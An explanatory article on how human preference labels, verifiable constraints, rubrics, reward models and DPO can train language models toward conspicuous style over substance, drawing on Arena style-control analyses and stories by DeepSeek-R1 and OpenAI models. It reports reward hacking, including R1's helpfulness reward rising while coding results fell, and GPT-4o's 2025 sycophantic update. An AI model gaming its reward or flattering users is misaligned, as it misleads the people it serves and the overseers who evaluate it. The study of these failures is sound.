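# How preference labels and instruction-following tests can reward matching a rubric over being useful

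## How do human choices and instruction checks become training signals?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. A model trained only this way may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, so developers train it further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. They give the model examples of good answers to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then they have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

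That last step depends on the scores. Developers can rarely observe whether an answer helped the person who asked for it, so they measure proxies, such as which of two answers a person picked, whether the answer kept to a word limit, or how many checklist items it satisfied. The same measures are also used to rank finished models. Critics argue that they favour answers that visibly have the requested features over answers that serve the person. Defenders reply that good presentation is part of serving someone. Judging between these views requires knowing what each measure records and how training uses it.

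### One prompt, three ways to score it

Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease clause and asks for an explanation in under 100 words. The clause says that the lease renews for another twelve months unless the tenant gives written notice at least sixty days before it ends.

Developers can score a model's answers by asking people to compare them. The model under training, called the policy, writes two answers to a prompt, and a paid rater or an ordinary user picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label marking the better one make up a preference pair. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert explains that developers ask for comparisons because judging is much easier than writing. Someone who could not draft a good explanation of a lease can often still pick the stronger of two drafts.

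Raters often also report how much better the preferred answer was. Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie for its early Claude models, while other interfaces offer five points with "about the same" in the middle. Nearly everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a strong preference and a slight one get the same label. Meta used preference strength in reward modelling for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale, according to Lambert in *Lecture 2*.

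A few lines of code can check a word limit without a human rater, by counting the words and returning a pass at 99 or fewer. An instruction that a short program can check is called a verifiable constraint, and the program or model that decides during training whether an answer meets a requirement is called the verifier. The verifier's result can serve directly as the reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Verifiable constraints can also be used to create preference pairs. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with the instruction to write all in lowercase and once without it, and labelling the lowercase answer the winner. Because code does the checking, no person has to label the pairs, and in narrow domains they can work better than pairs that someone judged for quality. However, a word-limit check measures only length, so the five-word answer "This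 clause is about renewal" passes.

A rubric covers more by listing weighted criteria for this one prompt, written perhaps by a lawyer or by another model. The list might give three points for saying that the lease renews automatically, three for the sixty-day deadline, two for saying that notice must be in writing, and one each for plain language and for staying under the limit. A language model acting as judge (an LLM judge) then marks each criterion as met or not met. An answer that met every criterion except the one about written notice would earn eight points out of ten, which training can use as a reward.

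An LLM judge can also compare two whole answers in place of a human rater. One common prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its reasoning and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert notes that such judges tend to do worse than purpose-trained scoring models on benchmarks that test this skill, but they are cheaper to set up, and developers use them widely in evaluation and training.

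### From choices to scores

Human raters cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into that score.

The raters supplied choices, however, and never numbers. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

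P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If one explanation of the lease scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, and the sigmoid gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The first answer should therefore win about 73 out of a hundred such comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores leaves the gap and the probability unchanged, so a reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to the other answer's reward.

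During training, developers start with the raters' choices and use the formula to find scores that would make those choices probable. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scored the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the chosen response 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is almost three times as strong.

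This is a useful approximation but, in Lambert's words, "not a law of nature". If raters overall prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. The single score also combines everything that influenced the raters, including accuracy, honesty, tone, length, format, and even the design of the interface they used to choose.

Reward models also don't always recover the choices well. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. The models agreed with the labels on 61.5%, 70% and 80% of evaluation pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest figure came from the only dataset labelled by humans. Newer and larger models score far higher on public benchmarks, and one with 70 billion parameters reached 96.6% on RewardBench. Those benchmarks use different pairs, so comparing the scores does not measure progress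 directly.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example of a wrong score. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A short, plain answer correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. A longer one opens with "Sure!", has phrases in bold and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the formula, that gap of 0.0156 gives the false answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred, barely above even, but a procedure that keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the false one every time.

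### From scores to a different model

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. Selection doesn't change the policy. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, the method becomes rejection sampling, and the policy becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning repeats this in a loop. The policy writes an answer, the reward model or verifier returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers which scored well become more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as follows:

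maximise: average reward − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, and its scores are much less trustworthy for answers that are very different.

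Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues first solved for the policy that best meets the goal above. This policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that formula gives an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the shared term cancels. The resulting expression depends only on the policy, the starting model and the preference pairs, so developers can train the policy on it directly. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes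 for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, since training began. Over an answer of a hundred tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models write), that is a shift of only about 10% per token. A modest preference, spread over many small choices of wording and layout, can therefore change what the model writes quite thoroughly. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still learns from the raters' labels, so if raters leaned towards bulleted answers, DPO will make bulleted answers more likely.

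### Complying, winning and helping

"A good answer" can mean one that followed the wording of the request, one that won a comparison, or one that later helped the person who asked, such as the tenant who has to do something about the lease. People discussing these methods easily shift from one meaning to another.

Suppose a 95-word explanation with a neat heading and three bullet points advises the tenant to give notice "in good time". It follows the instructions, and a rater who has no lease and is on the fortieth comparison of the day may well prefer it to a plainer answer. But the tenant who relies on it writes to the landlord a month before the lease ends, which is too late, and owes another year's rent. A 112-word explanation fails the word check but gets the tenant out of the lease, because it includes the deadline, the requirement to give notice in writing and a sentence to copy into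 the letter. The word limit still matters, because people who ask for fewer than 100 words often have a reason. If this tenant needed the text to fit a small box on a form, the longer answer would have been unhelpful too.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that validated almost anything users said. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the offline benchmarks looked fine and users in side-by-side tests preferred the new version, but expert testers reported that it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. The users' preference was genuine, but it didn't measure whether constant agreement was good for them.

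### What happens when training pushes on a proxy

All these signals are proxies that developers measure in place of a quantity they cannot measure. A word count is a proxy for brevity. A rubric lists what its writer thought of in advance, and a rater's choice records a first impression of whether a response will benefit someone else later. A reward model is a further step removed because it imitates those choices, so Lambert calls its accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

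A proxy can be quite accurate on ordinary answers but fail on answers that training has selected for their high scores. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where it still tracks what it was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

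Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns high rewards on new prompts too. Its training curves therefore look healthy, and only some other measurement can reveal that quality has dropped. Raising the reward while moving away from the quality it is meant to measure is commonly called reward hacking.

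How far developers can safely optimize against a reward model depends on how many comparisons it learned from. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence the developers allow and M is the number of comparisons. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. Because of the logarithm, large increases in data bring small gains. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41%.

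In both studies, however, the gold model supplies the labels and also defines true quality, so its labels are correct by definition. The studies measure how far a policy drifts from what the gold model rewards. Human raters can be wrong, and if they consistently favour a confident tone over a correct deadline, collecting more of their labels will train the reward model to reproduce that preference more accurately.

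### When the test becomes the target

Evaluation uses the same labels and checks as training but doesn't change the model. A laboratory might give a finished model five hundred prompts with word limits and count how many responses comply, much as the benchmark IFEval does with a range of instructions that code can check. If the model never trained on that check, a high pass rate is decent evidence that it follows instructions in general. Suppose the laboratory then uses the same counting program as the reward in its next round of training, and the pass rate rises to 99%. That result mainly shows that the model learned what the training rewarded. It is much weaker evidence that the model follows instructions the program doesn't check, and weaker still that its answers are useful to the person asking.

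The test and the reward can also overlap less exactly. Preference training reliably raises scores on chat benchmarks judged by an LLM, such as AlpacaEval, but Lambert observes that results do not improve proportionally in real use or on Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes. Longer answers raised benchmark scores so easily that AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark, WildBench, added corrections for length. In April 2024, one team reported a 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but it did not hold up against the leading models in real use. Developers who know this can give such scores less weight. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a version with better results in mathematics, code and reasoning instead of the versions that scored best with LLM judges.

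## Why might comparing short answers favour conspicuous style-matching?

AlpacaEval needed a correction for length because longer answers kept winning. Critics suspect that judges also favour any other feature they can spot quickly. Someone comparing two short answers can easily see whether each has the features the prompt asked for, but can rarely tell which one would help. A model can therefore win by conspicuous style-matching, which means showing a requested style or requirement through obvious markers, whether or not they serve the task. For example, it might pack a literary story with metaphors, or add a heading, bullets and bold text when asked to explain a lease clearly.

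The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Raters see brief answers, side by side and usually once each. This is observed, at least where people do the rating. On the public leaderboard Arena, as DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, two unnamed models answer a visitor's prompt, and the visitor votes before learning which is which.
2. Obvious markers cost less effort to notice than correctness or fitness for purpose. A heading registers immediately, while checking a notice period means reading the lease. Researchers have measured raters' leanings towards certain styles, but the idea that saved effort causes them is a conjecture.
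3. A rater who is impressed by a device once does not see it repeating across hundreds of answers. This follows from judging one pair at a time. It is a conjecture that raters would mark the device down if they did see the repetition.
4. Training amplifies whatever tips the choice. The mathematics of training implies this, and experiments with simulated raters have shown policies drifting towards a proxy's errors. How much of any released model's style comes from this process is a conjecture.
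5. The habit then appears where nobody asked for it. This is observed in particular cases, such as the OpenAI models that took to mentioning goblins, but nobody knows how many stock phrases have the same origin.

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't penalise repetition across answers. If a striking simile adds 0.2 to the score of the first answer, it also adds 0.2 to the thousandth, long after a magazine editor would have tired of it. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, similarly argues that preference training often makes a model's default output look better, while the loss of diversity shows only across many outputs.

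The formula behind DPO weights each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, so a small advantage in score can make a feature much more common. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain the simile and score 0.2 higher than otherwise similar answers, which is enough to win 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the odds of using the simile grow by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4, and the share of answers containing it rises from 5% to 28%. If the advantage is 0.5, enough to win 62% of comparisons, the share rises to 89%.

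The algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1 can magnify small differences further. It draws sixteen answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (a measure of their spread). Suppose fifteen answers score 5.0 and one with an extra simile scores 5.1. Its adjusted reward is nearly 4, the same as if it had scored 7.0. Other parts of the algorithm limit how much the model changes in one update, but if the answers are otherwise equally sound, the training signal comes entirely from the simile.

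### Two models write about grief

Justis Mills's *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* (March 2025) illustrates the argument with a close reading of very short stories by two models. One was DeepSeek-R1, which many users had praised for its creative writing. The other was an unreleased OpenAI model, known from a single story that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted. Mills had taught this kind of fiction to undergraduates and run a review that published it.

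Mills asked R1 for a story that might get into Smokelong, a leading flash fiction magazine. In one result, a jar holding a man's laughter shatters, and the sound pools on the floor like amber. The couple in the story have bottled sounds together for years, including "the wet sigh of a hospital ventilator". Mills pointed out that if one of them was dying on that ventilator, they would hardly have been collecting the noise together. The phrase sounds sorrowful but makes no sense in the story.

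Altman had asked for a metafictional story about AI and grief. Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own artifice, and the narrator does this by opening with its instructions and later describing the kitchen where a proper storyteller would have set the scene. Mills found that the story had all the expected traits of metafiction "in a purely checklist capacity" and did nothing inventive with any of them.

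A commenter called Coagulopath, replying to Mills, wrote that R1 seemed to pick from twenty or thirty stock images, such as shadows, echoes and whispers. It also italicised the last words of sentences and kept producing contrasts of the form "not this, but that". Coagulopath wrote that a reader could recognise the style on sight after about ten samples, but still considered R1 the best model yet for creative writing. A later comment suggested that reward hacking was the cause, and that the model had learned to appear profound because most people could no longer tell the difference and clicked approve anyway.

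In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist calls the central trick an "eyeball kick", a flashy turn of phrase that impresses the reader at once. The most distinctive kind in these stories joins something abstract to something concrete or sensory, as when the OpenAI narrator links sorrow with the taste of metal. Nostalgebraist found many such pairings in the work of both companies' models, even in a pastiche of Dickens, where the prompt called for a quite different manner. Nostalgebraist guessed that this was "convergent evolution", in which naive optimisation for literary quality had led both models to the same effects because those effects reliably look literary.

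Mills instead thought that a strong pull towards the most obvious choice determines the plot, the metaphors and almost every word. Grief is the most obvious theme for a very short story, and a shadow is the most obvious image for grief. That pull might come from learning to predict likely text, in which case preference labels would not be needed to explain it. But Gwern's essay describes the narrowing as a side effect of post-training, which makes text prediction less likely to be the full explanation.

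All of this rests on close reading of a few samples and guesses about why they read as they do. One commenter objected that Mills had used a prompt with little detail and compared R1's first drafts with the best work selected by a magazine. The commenter had GPT-4.5 study published stories, list twenty ideas, write a story from one and revise it line by line, but Mills saw the same habits in the result. Mills did like a story by Claude about pigeons who build a civilisation, so the habits were not equally strong in every story.

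*StoryScope* (2026) is more systematic, and tabulates the narrative features that distinguish stories by people, Claude and GPT models. Characters introduced through dialogue and revelations held back until late helped to identify the human stories. Prominent gossip and a narrator looking back from a great distance helped to identify GPT's, and how strongly events escalate helped to identify Claude's. These features concern plotting more than phrasing. Because the table lists differences between authors, it would also tend to miss anything the two model families have in common, so it can't show whether both tend to use eyeball kicks.

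### Cheap tricks and experienced readers

Scott Alexander returned to the case in May 2026 in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*. He proposed that a model with limited capacity, under strong pressure to perform, learns tricks that are easy to produce and work on untrained readers. It can memorise a couple of dozen resonant words, learn a routine for joining a concrete object to an abstract one, and scatter the resulting phrases through a story. Such a phrase sounds literary for the half-second before the reader notices that it is meaningless. Alexander adds that some of the lines do make sense, and are grating only because there is another one every three sentences.

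Alexander quotes at length a Kenyan writer who describes a human parallel. Kenya's primary-school leaving exam included a forty-minute composition marked out of 40, and a child's place at a good secondary school could depend on it. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb and to have their characters stride purposefully or trudge wearily rather than walk. Alexander describes candidates with limited English, under pressure to sound clever, writing for markers who also had limited English. No reward model was involved, so high stakes and a marker who rewards conspicuous vocabulary seem to be enough to produce similar prose, though this is one person's recollection and Alexander's reading of it.

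Alexander then defines poor taste as overuse of the easiest tricks, which everyone naturally likes but people with long exposure to an art form come to find irritating. Alexander also defends those pleasures. Alexander's small daughter gets more joy from the song "Choo Choo Train" than Alexander can remember getting from anything, and banning every easy pleasure would leave most people surrounded by things they found ugly. On this account, a rater who enjoys an eyeball kick has made no mistake. The vote accurately records how a first encounter feels, but it is a poor guide to how the two-hundredth will feel to someone who uses the model every day.

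### Who or what rewarded the style?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, labelled the preference pairs for the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness, whereas Alexander thought it likely that minimally trained people had rated both models' attempts. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear enough difference. It chose the final 66,000 pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. DeepSeek prompted V3 to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes, and to consider creativity and novelty "when needed". This part of the training included creative writing prompts.

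According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 had itself learned partly from a model's opinions. DeepSeek had V3 judge answers to open-ended questions, with several votes on each, and used the verdicts as feedback in V3's own training. People contributed to R1 elsewhere, by rewriting and checking some of the examples it imitated, but hurried human reading cannot be the direct source of whatever the helpfulness reward favoured. Only the parts of the argument that apply to any judge, human or not, still hold. Such a judge compares two answers at a time, may respond to markers of quality, and never sees the repetition.

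Some evidence suggests that AI judges respond to such markers. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, then added bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon until some versions were almost complete nonsense. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher for literary quality, even with their reasoning features switched on. Heilig warned that developers who use models to judge other models could pass this preference on. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told The Star it was unclear whether humans are so different, and Heilig's tests cannot settle that without human ratings of the same sentences.

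R1 could also exploit its helpfulness reward. DeepSeek found that the reward could keep rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Over that stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its score on a mathematics contest rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. This is what one would expect if the preference rewards mostly trained R1 to produce what judges like. It doesn't establish that those rewards caused R1's literary habits, because the stage mixed several kinds of data and DeepSeek did not measure such habits.

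Another possibility is that the models picked up the style from each other. DeepSeek noticed that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, although it had not added any deliberately. R1 was trained from the same base model. Coagulopath believed that nearly every language model trains on text from ChatGPT, and Gwern argues in an essay that even models without preference training end up imitating it. R1 and the OpenAI model might then resemble each other through inheritance rather than convergent evolution. A model trained only on text written before ChatGPT existed would help distinguish the two explanations. If optimisation produces eyeball kicks by itself, preference training should bring them out in that model too. Inheritance would still not explain how ChatGPT acquired its habits.

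### When does a taste for style lower substance?

Suppose a judge of either kind does overvalue style. Whether the substance of the chosen answers suffers depends on how style and substance vary together, which a toy model can make exact. Give every draft two qualities, visible style V and substance S. Across drafts, each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The rater's score is:

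score = 0.8V + 0.4S + noise

Style counts twice as much as substance. The noise represents inattention and mood, and has a standard deviation of 0.4. The model writes sixteen drafts, as R1 did for each training question, and the rater keeps the highest-scoring one.

On average, the highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The rater therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations of score, and V and S each share in that gain to the extent that they move with the score. Write ρ for the correlation between style and substance, which runs from −1, where more of one always means less of the other, to 1, where they rise together. Then:

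average change in V = 1.77 × (0.8 + 0.4ρ) / √(0.96 + 0.64ρ)

average change in S = 1.77 × (0.4 + 0.8ρ) / √(0.96 + 0.64ρ)

The square root is the standard deviation of the score. Inside it, 0.96 is the sum of the squares of the two weights, 0.8 and 0.4, and of the noise's standard deviation, 0.4. The other term is twice the product of the two weights, multiplied by ρ.

| Correlation between style and substance | Change in style | Change in substance |
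|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.56 | +1.25 |
| 0 | +1.44 | +0.72 |
| −0.5 | +1.32 | 0 |
| −0.6 | +1.30 | −0.19 |
| −0.8 | +1.27 | −0.63 |

If style and substance are independent, a rater who cares twice as much about style still ends up with better substance. With these weights, substance falls only if the two compete quite strongly, with a correlation ρ below −0.5 (the point where 0.4 + 0.8ρ becomes negative). If the rater cared four times as much about style, substance would fall at any correlation below −0.25.

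Neither the noise nor the number of drafts changes that threshold. Extra drafts only push the result further in the same direction. At a correlation of −0.6, choosing the best of a hundred drafts lowers substance by 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the best of sixteen. Style improves by a similar amount in every row of the table, so a developer who tracked only polish would have little warning that substance had begun to fall.

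A taste for style can also reduce the improvement in substance without making anything worse. A rater who ignored style, but kept the same 0.4 weight on substance and the same noise, would raise substance by 1.25 whatever the correlation between style and substance. When the two are independent, the style-loving rater raises substance by 0.72, about two-fifths less. At a correlation of 0.5, the two raters do equally well. Above that, the style-loving rater does better, because style is then a useful clue to substance that is hard to judge directly.

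The relevant correlation between style and substance is the one among drafts of the same answer, and a fixed length can easily make it negative. In a 100-word explanation of a lease, a heading and a reassuring opening use up words that could state the notice deadline. In a 300-word story, each new metaphor leaves less space for events. Among human writers the correlation may well be positive, because people who can write a polished sentence have often thought carefully about what it says. Coagulopath admitted to reading on that assumption, treating skilful prose as a sign that the ideas would be worth the effort. The same habit could help a rater choose between two human authors but mislead them when they compare sixteen drafts from one model.

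## Do human raters prefer style over substance?

DeepSeek's preference labels for R1 came from a model, so R1's habits are weak evidence about what people like. People's own choices are better evidence, and Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has the largest public collection of them. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard drew on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models (Arena, 2026). Visitors ask whatever they like, so most votes can't be checked against an answer key. Statisticians can still estimate how closely the votes follow length and layout, and other researchers have put errors into answers to see whether raters notice.

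### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

Arena applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models, giving each one a single strength. By August 2024 some of the results looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and well above Claude 3 Opus, although many users thought the Claude models were better. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group then running the site tested whether style was responsible by adding four terms to the formula:

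P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength_A − strength_B + γ_length × z_length + γ_lists × z_lists + γ_headers × z_headers + γ_bold × z_bold)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly votes follow that difference. For length, the difference is:

z_length = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing the length difference by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token gap gives about 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalised these values so that readers could compare the coefficients.

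The strengths and the coefficients are estimated together, so if a model wins mostly when its answers are longer than its opponent's, the length term accounts for some of those wins and the model's estimated strength is lower.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of lists. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding terms for tone and emojis, and got similar coefficients.

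| Style feature | August 2024 | August 2024, leaving out length | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

The middle column shows that lists look fairly important until the formula includes length, when their coefficient falls by almost three-quarters. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was an association with length.

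Controlling for all four features changed the leaderboard rankings, both overall and on the prompts LMSYS classed as hard. Several models share a rank because the votes were too close to rank one above another.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
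| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell a long way, and Claude 3 Opus rose. Controlling for length alone moved Opus only from 16th to 14th, but controlling for formatting as well moved it to 10th. Its answers presumably had much less formatting than its rivals', so even small formatting coefficients affected its rank.

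Changes in rank can make style's effect on individual votes look bigger than it is. On the November 2026 leaderboard, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would beat the fifteenth model in about 55% of comparisons. When models are that close, a mild preference for longer answers can reorder many of them even if most voters mainly judge the content.

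### Tone, position and speed

Chen and colleagues had a Gemini model sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These are raw win rates, and the more cheerful models might also have been better overall. In the full formula, which adjusts for differences between models, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285 and a neutral tone −0.0258. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for emojis was practically zero, at −0.0039.

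Arena still uses this method. Arena's *FAQ* says the site extends the Bradley-Terry formula with features for style control, and the code released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes that extension. But the correction doesn't suit every kind of question. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it made the plain formula the default for the search leaderboard. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

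In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters tended to favour the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each tendency. An answer's place on the screen, unlike its length, has nothing to do with its quality, so the preference for the left shows that at least some votes respond to something that can't make an answer more useful.

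France's government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly about conversations in French. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) list several biases that might affect those votes. Voters may favor longer, more confident or more conversational answers, or ones with more emojis, even when the information in them is no better. They may also give too much weight to the first few words or see a faster model as more fluent, and some may vote without reading both answers. The paper does not measure these biases, so it can't show which ones matter. Arena's results suggest that they differ a lot in size, since length had a large coefficient and emojis had one near zero.

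Termignon and colleagues also point out that people on such sites often submit short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help with a real task. Someone who invents a question about leases won't use the answer, so they may never learn that the winning answer gave the wrong notice period.

### Longer answers may deserve to win

The coefficient on length shows that longer answers tend to win more often than the strengths of the models would predict. It doesn't show that length misled anyone. Imagine 1,000 comparisons in which the longer answer wins 550 times. Two quite different groups of voters could produce that result:

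- **Careful readers.** In 300 of the comparisons, the longer answer includes something important that the shorter one leaves out, and it wins 200 of those. In the other 700 the answers are equally good, and the longer one wins half, or 350.
- **Hurried readers.** In 100 of the comparisons, the voter simply picks the longer answer. In the other 900, length makes no difference and the longer answer wins half, or 450.

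Length would have the same coefficient for both groups if the formula didn't measure what the answers said. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and describes its analysis as observational. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

Controlling a ranking for style can remove some of the effect of substance. Removing the effect of length corrects an unfair advantage if voters were hurried, but if they read carefully, it takes credit away from models that included information that shorter answers left out. An experiment could separate the two cases by padding answers with sentences that add nothing, because careful readers would have no reason to prefer the padded versions. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

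In some collections of human labels, chosen and rejected answers differ only slightly in length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words. Oprea and Bâra report that individual features had weak effects, although combinations influenced what reward models learned.

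This small average gap suggests that raters don't just pick whatever is longest, but it can hide a real preference for length if the two answers in each pair have similar lengths. Suppose they always differ by 160 characters. If raters choose the longer one 55% of the time, chosen answers will be 16 characters longer on average (0.55 × 160 − 0.45 × 160). If the answers differ by only 80 characters, the same gap means that raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. Opposite preferences can also cancel out. Raters might like detailed answers to ordinary questions and brief refusals of dangerous ones, and HH-RLHF contains both kinds of prompt.

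### Do voters choose the more accurate answer?

In July 2026 Arena directly measured one part of substance, factuality. It randomly sampled about 130,000 comparisons from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard, and picked out the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. Search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the answer with the higher average counted as more factual. Across more than two million claims, 87% in the text comparisons and 89% in the search comparisons were true.

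Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. It called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that neither is a good predictor of the other. Arena suggests that a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win the vote while introducing mistakes. When factuality gets more weight, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tend to rise or hold steady, Anthropic's and Google's tend to fall or hold steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 drops sharply.

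The comparison is between models, though, so it doesn't measure how often voters picked the less accurate of two answers. Averaging also favours answers that make few claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, while an answer with only two claims, both true, scores 1. Whether a voter was wise to prefer the longer answer depends on which claim was false. The tenant might be unharmed by a wrong date for a court case but would lose a year's rent if the notice period were wrong.

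Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) lists the combined ranking as an optional correction that visitors have to switch on. By default, the ranking gives factuality a quarter of the weight and human votes the rest. Arena doesn't treat style control as a substitute for this correction. It worries that polish hides errors, and checking for errors addresses that more directly than penalising polish.

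Controlled experiments show more clearly what raters miss. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. The raters favored answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It can be reasonable to prefer a full answer with one error to a very short one that may leave most of the question unanswered, but it is harder to defend preferring a false statement to a grammatical mistake.

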